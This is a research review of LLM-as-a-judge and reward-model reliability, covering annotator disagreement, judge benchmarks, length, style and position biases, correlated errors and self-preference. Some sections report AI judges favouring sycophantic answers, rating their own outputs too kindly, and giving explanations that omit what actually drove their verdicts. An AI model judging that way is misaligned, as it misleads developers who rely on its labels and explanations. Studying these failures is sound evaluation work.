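A more accurate judge can score lower on agreement with people, because copying their mistakes raises the score. If annotators choose the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, a judge that always finds the better answer will agree with them only 80% of the time. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that this is a risk on hard problems, where crowdworkers short of time may favour the longer or more plausible answer.

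Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied two datasets that record each annotator's choice. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer separately. Even with slight preferences excluded, annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

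Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand came from differences in taste or from prompts that people could read in more than one way, so collecting more labels would not reveal a right answer. Length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. For example, one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got answers of 356 and 53 words, either of which could suit a reader.

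A judge could record a tie when annotators disagree about a pair, but the one Zhang and colleagues tested usually named a winner. It did so in 73.8% of the contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed on a winner (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a potentially harmful request or refuse, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

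Reward models trained on human labels had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in reward between two responses was similar whether or not annotators disagreed about them, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. A reward model can therefore fail to reproduce disagreement recorded in its human training data.

A single person may also find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how a forced choice then distorts the comparison with a judge. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 40 would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30 only "not toxic", and 30 either label. If the last group splits evenly, 55 people will choose "toxic". A judge that accepts the labels in the same proportions, but always chooses "not toxic" when both fit,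 will choose "toxic" only 40% of the time. The majority labels differ even though the judge and the people accept each label equally often.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover people's underlying views unless the instructions cover cases where more than one label is reasonable, for example with a "maybe" option. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight judges against forced-choice labels, but first when the researchers accounted for every label that people found reasonable. The later conference version, which covers 11 tasks and nine LLMs, reports that standard validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen by the researchers' method.

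### Tests with known answers

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, the source of the 319 adversarial pairs that Jeong and colleagues used. Its other 100 pairs come from existing preference data, which the researchers edited until one answer objectively followed the instruction better. They made the most common type of adversarial pair by matching a weak model's answer to the instruction with a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. They then dropped adversarial candidates that ChatGPT usually judged correctly. Two of the researchers independently judged a sample of 80 pairs and agreed on 94%.

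With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.1% of the adversarial pairs. The best prompt, which gave it rules and had it write its own criteria and reference answer first, raised this to 82.8%. ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored barely above chance at best, though the filtering made the test especially hard for ChatGPT.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models, one trained on human labels and the other on labels from LLMs. They were right on 70% and 68% of the ordinary pairs, respectively, but on only 38% and 31% of the adversarial pairs, which is worse than chance. Training on human labels did not prevent the reward model from preferring attractive answers that ignored the instruction.

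Across all 419 pairs, GPT-4's accuracy comes to 76% with the plain prompt and 87% with the best one. In the 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 scored highest, at 90.0%. The prompts differed, and the margin of error is about three points, so the improvement over a well-prompted GPT-4 is modest.

JudgeBench tests harder problems. Tan and colleagues took questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When it gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, they paired one of each. This gave 350 pairs in which both answers have the same style. Judges see each pair in both orders and must choose the correct answer consistently.

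GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a more detailed one. Tan and colleagues describe this as little better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would score only 25%, because it would have to be right with the two answers in both orders. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9% in 2025 at its highest reasoning setting.

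*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with four answers, one of them correct, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and checked the mathematics by hand. But for factual accuracy they accepted a label when two LLMs agreed on it, so about a quarter of the test depends on LLM judgements.

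A small dedicated reward model got the top score in the paper, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, but they scored only 61.9% and 41.9% on checking precise instructions, such as a ban on a particular letter.

More recent judges do very well when the correct verdict is clear. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026) had them classify answers by accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right 97.1% of the time overall but only 63.1% of the time on ambiguous items, which accounted for 52 of its 53 errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on only about a third of the ambiguous items, and about 97% of its errors there were too lenient, so they reflect bias rather than noise.

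### Whether a judge has to be able to solve the task

Checking a solution might seem easier than finding one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench problems as well as judge them:

| Model | Correct when solving | Correct when judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

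The scores are close, and the model that solved the most problems was also the best judge. But all four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 60% of the pairs.

A judge can solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it. If GPT-4o had judged correctly whenever it could solve the problem and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 66%, but it scored 56.6%. Zheng and colleagues had earlier seen GPT-4 misjudge answers to elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was judging seem to have misled it. In a small test, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers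 and then used its own solution as a reference.

Models also have trouble spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, its accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. This matters for pipelines such as Kimi K2's, in which a model judges its own answers during training.

Some verdicts depend on information that a judge can't work out for itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without the source documents they needed to check an answer. The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy on faulty answers with its accuracy on error-free ones, so guessing would score 0.5. On one collection of datasets, the best judge without the sources scored 0.587 and the worst judge with them scored 0.775, so having the sources mattered more than which model was judging.

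### How far judges' errors coincide

The audit by Yang and colleagues covers eight judges: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They added GLM-5.1 and another model, mimo-v2-pro, for reference. No judge was best on all four datasets, and a larger model helped on some much more than on others:

| Dataset | Standard | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
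|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Known better answer | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | Human preference | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | Three-level label | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

On PandaLM, a test set of general instructions, the smallest Qwen3 model agreed with people as often as a model almost 19 times its size. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instruction, the smaller model scored 21 points lower. A developer who chose between them using only PandaLM's human preferences could therefore pick a judge that often gets this wrong. The four MiniMax releases showed no statistically reliable gain from one to the next on any dataset.

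Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly a judge's errors are correlated when it judges the same pair several times. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the judge is either always right or always wrong on a given pair. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models, even though the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 to allow some variation.

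Correlations this high remove most of the benefit of voting. If three verdicts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, that figure falls to 80.5% under the model Yang and colleagues fitted to their data. In their experiment, taking five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Labelling every training pair several times with one judge would therefore correct few of its mistakes.

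Different models share errors too. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels were less accurate than they would be if their members' errors were independent. In *NormasTCU*, LLM judges agreed more with each other than with people. The kappas between judges ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, though the highest may come from one model answering two versions of the prompt. The best kappa between any judge and any person was 0.53. Part of this gap came from judges scoring more strictly or leniently than people did, since the judges with the smallest such bias agreed with people best.

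A panel of judges may therefore perform little better than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a vote among eight untrained judges was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

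## Experiments that change the length, style or order of answers

Agreement rates show how often a judge differs from people, but not which features of an answer led to the difference. Researchers test a feature, such as length, by changing it while keeping the content as close to the original as they can, then counting how often the verdict changes. If a judge prefers answer A but switches to answer B after researchers pad B with empty sentences, the padding probably caused the switch.

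Without people's verdicts on the same pairs, such a test can't show whether a judge inherited a bias, and few studies collect them.

### Five features tested on people and models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means exaggerated agreement with the user. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

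To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any general polish that GPT-4o adds should affect both answers equally.

Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs. The researchers measured how often a model preferred the inflated version, and how often its choice conflicted with the human majority, which they call miscalibration.

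Overall, the models favoured the inflated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with people's in 39.4%. The features differed a lot:

- **Lists:** Models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists too. The reward models conflicted with people in only about 15% of these pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** The reward models favoured both far more than people did, and conflicted with them in over half of the pairs.
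- **Sycophancy:** People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the LLM judges 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

Ties account for part of the conflict. People could call a tie, which the researchers counted as not preferring the inflated answer. The models always had to choose, so a model that picked the inflated answer when people had called a tie counted as disagreeing with them.

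### Why this suggests amplification

The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the verdicts. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for the labels of a strong reward model. The model's labels clearly favoured the inflated features, which people slightly disfavoured. If the model simply copied people, its correlation would be close to theirs.

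The reward models' training data contained only some of this preference. The researchers took a sample of that data and treated its labels as human. In the sample, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was just 54.4%.

A reward model can turn a slight preference like this into a consistent choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. If a reward model learns exactly that bonus for jargon, it will pick the answer with jargon in 100% of pairs that differ in nothing else. A reward model that usually chooses the inflated version can therefore do so even if the bonus it learned is small. But even a small bonus matters in reinforcement learning, because the language model can get it on almost any prompt.

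A reward model may also learn a bias that the annotators didn't have, because their labels record which answer they chose but not why. In ordinary data, jargon can accompany real expertise, so the model may learn to favor jargon when annotators were choosing answers for their expertise. The human results fit this explanation, since the correlation between jargon and human preference was lower in the altered pairs than in the training data.

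This analysis of training data covers only the four reward models, so the source of the LLM judges' strong preference for sycophancy is less clear. They may have learned it from human labels, because *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that matching the user's beliefs and biases strongly predicted which answers people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Even if they did, their preference is stronger than that of the people who judged the altered pairs.

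To correct the reward models, the researchers added training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. These pairs trained the models not to prefer an answer because it had the feature.

The extra training reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the inflated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. A developer who wants to match human preferences therefore has to measure them before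 penalising a feature.

### Length and references in ordinary answers

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges, as cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). This finding alone can't show whether the shared bias is a format effect or a learned bias.

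Other studies compare people and LLM judges on unaltered answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to 12 LLM judges. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the 12 judges chose it more often than people did.

People chose the longer answer 10.2 percentage points more often than an even split, and judges chose it 14.9 points more often. About two thirds of the judges' preference for longer answers thus also appears in the human labels. Some of this preference may be justified, because the longer answers in this dataset may have been better. The experiment can't isolate the effect of length, since the longer answers also differed in content.

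Judges favoured longer answers more than people did, and this gap grew with the difference in length. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but judges chose it 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The gap was also larger for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4). In Hindi, where annotators favoured longer answers especially often, judges chose them slightly less often than the annotators did.

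In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied answers to scientific questions. They took 12,249 human comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from the ResearchQA dataset, and asked four open models to judge the same pairs. They then used regression to estimate how each measured feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, with the other features held constant.

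One of these features was the variety of sources, which Hou and colleagues measured by entropy. Four citations to four different sources score 2 bits. If three of the four cite the same source, the score is about 0.8. The table shows the estimated change in win rate, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over the other on a feature grows by one standard deviation:

| Feature | People, SciArena | Judges, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Judges, ResearchQA |
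|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 and +8.8 for two; no reliable effect for two |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −12.8 and −2.1 for two; no reliable effect for two | −6.5 | No comparable penalty |
| Length | No reliable effect | Positive for three of four | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three of four |

Whether LLM judges favour length more than people do depends on the dataset. In SciArena, three of the four judges favoured longer answers, while people had no reliable length preference. In ResearchQA, people preferred longer answers about twice as strongly as any judge did. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge answers, had no reliable length preference in either dataset.

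People also penalised ResearchQA answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by an estimated 10.1 points. The LLM judges showed no comparable penalty. Unlike the people, they couldn't open the cited sources, but the mismatch was visible in the answers.

These estimates are correlations, so an unmeasured feature could explain some of them. Hou and colleagues therefore also altered the reference lists, although they tested only the LLM judges this way. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer the altered answer. Every judge reacted more strongly to incorrect past years than to future years, even though future years are obviously impossible. The judges were sensitive to the references, but their reactions did not clearly depend on whether the references were valid.

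### The order of the answers

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders reveals position bias. If the judge chooses the first answer both times, its label for that pair in a preference dataset depends only on which answer the developer showed first.

In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B chose the first answer in both orders 45.7% of the time and the second answer in both orders 3.5% of the time. Position had much less effect on newer and larger judges. The figures were 2.2% and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.0% and 6.1% for GPT-5, which slightly favored the second answer.

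A judge can be unstable without favouring either position. Qwen3-32B chose whichever answer came first in both orders 4.9% of the time and whichever came second 5.7% of the time, so it had almost no overall preference for either position. But it kept only 68.1% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and most of the changes were between a tie and a winner.

Leaving out ties, the annotators preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. The experiment doesn't measure how order affects people, though, because only one person labelled each pair, in only one order, and the A answers may have been better.

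### The CALM tests and their 2026 rerun

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges for 12 biases with a framework called CALM. Four of its tests alter an answer by padding it, giving it an emotional tone, adding a fake citation or breaking its reasoning. Five change other parts of the prompt:

- the order of the answers
- the names of the models that supposedly wrote them
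- a claim about which answer most people prefer
- an irrelevant detail, such as an assistant's love of pasta
- a note about an assistant's identity, such as "Female"

The last three tests examine step-by-step reasoning, awareness that someone has refined an answer, and a judge's scores for its own answers.

No judge was the most robust on every test. Claude 3.5, which generally resisted bias best, kept only 61% of its verdicts when a claim about majority opinion was added. Some judges favoured padded answers and others avoided them. The biases were stronger on pairs from preference-training datasets than on mathematics and science questions, probably because the answers in the training pairs were closer in quality.

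In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of the tests on seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. They made two changes that affect how to read the results.

Sending each original prompt twice made it possible to separate order bias from random variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 96% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again, but only 59% when the answers swapped places. The difference of 37 percentage points is the effect of order beyond chance.

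Second, they tested padding and citations on the better answer as well as the worse one. CALM padded only the worse answer, and its published example of a fake citation also used the worse answer. A judge that is biased against padding can look unbiased in that test, because it would have rejected the worse answer anyway.

The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each change affected beyond chance. For broken reasoning, where the verdict should change, it shows how many flaws the judge overlooked:

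| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Fake citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
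| Fake citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Position bias has declined more clearly than the other biases, but it may still matter when the answers are similar, as they often are in preference training. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5-Chat's verdicts on similar answers often changed when the order of the answers changed, although some of those changes could be random variation.

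Claims about majority opinion also have little effect on the newer judges, but the comparison over time is less certain. GPT-4o kept 79% of its verdicts after such a claim in the original CALM tests and 92% in the rerun, which used a different set-up, so part of the apparent progress could come from the test.

Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it 9 to 13 percentage points more often, but the 2026 judges chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when it was padded. This is compatible with Mikhailov and colleagues' finding that judges preferred longer answers, because they tested earlier judges and their longer answers often had more content, whereas CALM's padding adds words without information. A developer who corrects for a preference for length could therefore make a newer judge's labels worse.

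Fake citations show the same reversal. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favor answers that contained them, while GPT-4o and all five newer judges tended to mark those answers down. For the typical 2026 judge, adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised accuracy from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. Both changes came from the judges' reaction to the citation, so the higher accuracy does not show better judgment.

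Avoiding these citations may be sensible. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo had attributed an invented remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela, and a careful person might also mark an answer down for this. The researchers didn't test real citations or ask people to judge the altered pairs.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. But both answers in these pairs were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite can make a mathematics solution less clear, so some changed verdicts may have been right. The same rewrites also tended to change many judges' verdicts, which suggests that much of the effect came from those particular texts.

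### Biases that a verdict or explanation can hide

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. The typical one cost about 1/37 as much as the typical 2026 LLM judge, which would make it attractive for labelling large datasets.

All eight judges had a position bias, which affected 8% to 24% of their verdicts. Two of them were versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five newer LLM judges. A claim about majority opinion changed 26% and 27% of these two judges' verdicts, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B itself. A bias that has faded in one kind of judge can therefore be strong in another kind built from the same model. The difference could come from the additional training, the missing explanation or the way the model gives its verdict.

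The typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts in the tests of order, citations, majority claims and emotional tone. Counting only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would affect a reward model trained on the probabilities as soft labels.

Developers also can't rely on a judge's explanation to reveal a bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) falsely labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer by 30 percentage points, yet the dates never appeared in its explanations. They appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's explanations and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, but the two models' choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The study tested older judges, and it had no human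 comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would react to the dates or admit it.

### Where each bias comes from

The evidence supports a firm classification for only a few of these biases:

| Bias | Do people share it on the same pairs? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Yes, about as strongly as reward models | Format effect or learned bias; the design can't separate them |
| Length | Often, but the strength varies by dataset | Partly shared with people; the excess is specific to some judges |
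| Jargon | Much less than reward models | Learned bias, exaggerated by the reward models |
| Vagueness | Much less than reward models or LLM judges | Specific to the models in its strength; origin unclear |
| Sycophancy | Not clearly; people chose it about half the time | Specific to LLM judges in its strength, but possibly learned from human labels |
| Variety of sources | Yes, in both datasets | Format effect or learned bias; the evidence is correlational |
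| Ignoring mismatched references | No, people penalise them | Judge-specific |
| Position | Not measured | Depends on the ranking format, but its strength varies widely between judges |
| Emotional tone, fake citations in CALM, majority claims and false dates | Not measured | These designs don't allow a classification |

Position bias can arise only when a judge sees more than one answer, as in ranking, but its size also depends on the judge. The 2026 LLM judges showed far less of it than GPT-3.5 Turbo did when asked the same question.

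A full test of style would have both people and LLM judges rate and rank the same altered answers. Tripathi and colleagues tested only judges, so their finding that style influences rankings more than ratings may not apply to people.

Scoring each answer separately instead of comparing two may not be enough to remove a judge's biases. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* score answers separately, and they still favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did. Seeing two answers side by side during judging can't explain those preferences, although the models were trained on labels from comparisons.

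## Whether judges favour their own outputs and related models

Human annotators rarely judge answers they wrote, but LLM judges often do. Kimi K2 ranks its own answers during training, and the AlpacaEval leaderboard has used a version of GPT-4 to grade its own answers. A judge has a self-preference if it favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Self-preference is the clearest candidate for a weakness that human annotators lack.

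### Why a judge's win rate for itself is not enough

Research on this question largely starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Models compared their own news summaries with another model's, and those that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But a model may prefer its own summary because it is better, so how often it picks its own summary isn't enough to show whether it is biased.

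*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the win rate a judge gives itself can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Three outside models gave Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so a comparison of the two models' own judgements would have made Qwen seem to favour itself.

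Later studies use three kinds of control, each with a drawback:

| Control | What the researchers measure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from other judges or people | How much higher the judge rates itself than they do | Other LLM judges can have biases of their own |
| Answers of equal quality | How often the judge still picks its own | Someone has to decide which answers are equal |
| Questions with known answers | How often the judge accepts its own wrong answers | A weak judge accepts many wrong answers, whoever wrote them |

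### Bias or poor judgement

Chen and colleagues use the first control. Their measure is the judge's win rate for itself minus the win rate that the outside models give it. In Bradley-Terry terms, it is:

sigmoid(d + b) − sigmoid(d)

Here d is the true quality gap between the two answers, and b is the bonus the judge gives its own answer. The researchers compared the outside models' judgments with people's on 100 pairs, and the two agreed on 74% of them.

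By this measure, larger models were less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Models with extra training in reasoning were not reliably less biased. Self-preference also appeared in models with no post-training. In one set of comparisons, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points and its post-trained version scored 0.2. So a pretrained judge, like the main one in Constitutional AI, may still favour its own outputs.

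A very weak judge can get a high bias score without favouring its own answers, though. Suppose a tiny model chooses at random between its own answers and those of a far stronger model, which gives it a win rate of 50%. If outside models give it a win rate of 8%, its measured bias is 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival, and replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also wrong or worse. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, its mistakes don't depend on who wrote the answer. They applied the test to four earlier experimental designs, covering 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference against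 the judge's own answers.

One of those designs came from Chen and colleagues and used the same published answers. The table shows the average probability that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes gave to the worse answer. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
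| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The small Qwen models chose bad answers regardless of which model wrote them. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. On this evidence, larger Qwen models judge more accurately but have a stronger self-preference, which reverses the earlier conclusion about size.

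The substitute answers match the judge's own only in being wrong or worse, so they may be more or less convincing. A judge may also accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the error it made when answering, rather than because it favours its own work. This could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on JudgeBench fell by about 20 points when it judged its own solutions. The cause makes little difference for training data, because the same wrong label results either way.

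### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models on 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three human experts grouped answers of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs in a set chosen to be difficult.

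Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers. The last column of the table shows how often the judge chose correctly between answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

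| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

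Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference either way. Stronger models were not reliably less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate judge on clear pairs, but it also favoured its own answers the most. Among the 13 judges that were right on at least 80% of clear pairs, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three had a preference of 8 points or less in either direction.

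The baseline corrects for unstable verdicts but doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues present it as a way to do so. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict after a swap. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would therefore get a positive score even if it favoured everyone's long answers equally. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might score below zero because its own answers are plainer than the ones it prefers.

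The study also tested a remedy on four models with high self-preference. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

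### Self-preference with a rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) tested 12 judges for self-preference when they only check whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, a task that might seem to leave less room for it. Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems whose tests served as the criteria. The third, HealthBench, covers medical conversations, and its criteria require more discretion, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference.

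For each judge, the researchers measured how often it passed an answer on criteria that the answer had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means that the judge was stricter with its own answers.

| Judge | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
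| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of all the tests, so its ratio of 20 compares mostly small error rates and does not mean that it was usually wrong about its own code. GPT-5 is also strong at programming, so its failures may be harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, its ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, which is not clearly different from 1.

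On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. An LLM judge may therefore not be neutral even on a criterion that a program can check, though the size of the bias varies a great deal from task to task.

The two Llama judges favoured themselves on code and were stricter with themselves on HealthBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a ratio well above 1 on code, but in the equal-quality test it preferred other models' answers to everyday requests. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's self-preference on one kind of task holds for another.

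On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than expected from how it scored other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. These figures may be too low, because the five reference judges came from the same families as the judges under test. When the researchers removed each judge's own family from the reference, GPT-oss-120B's self-preference ratio rose from 1.00 to about 1.3.

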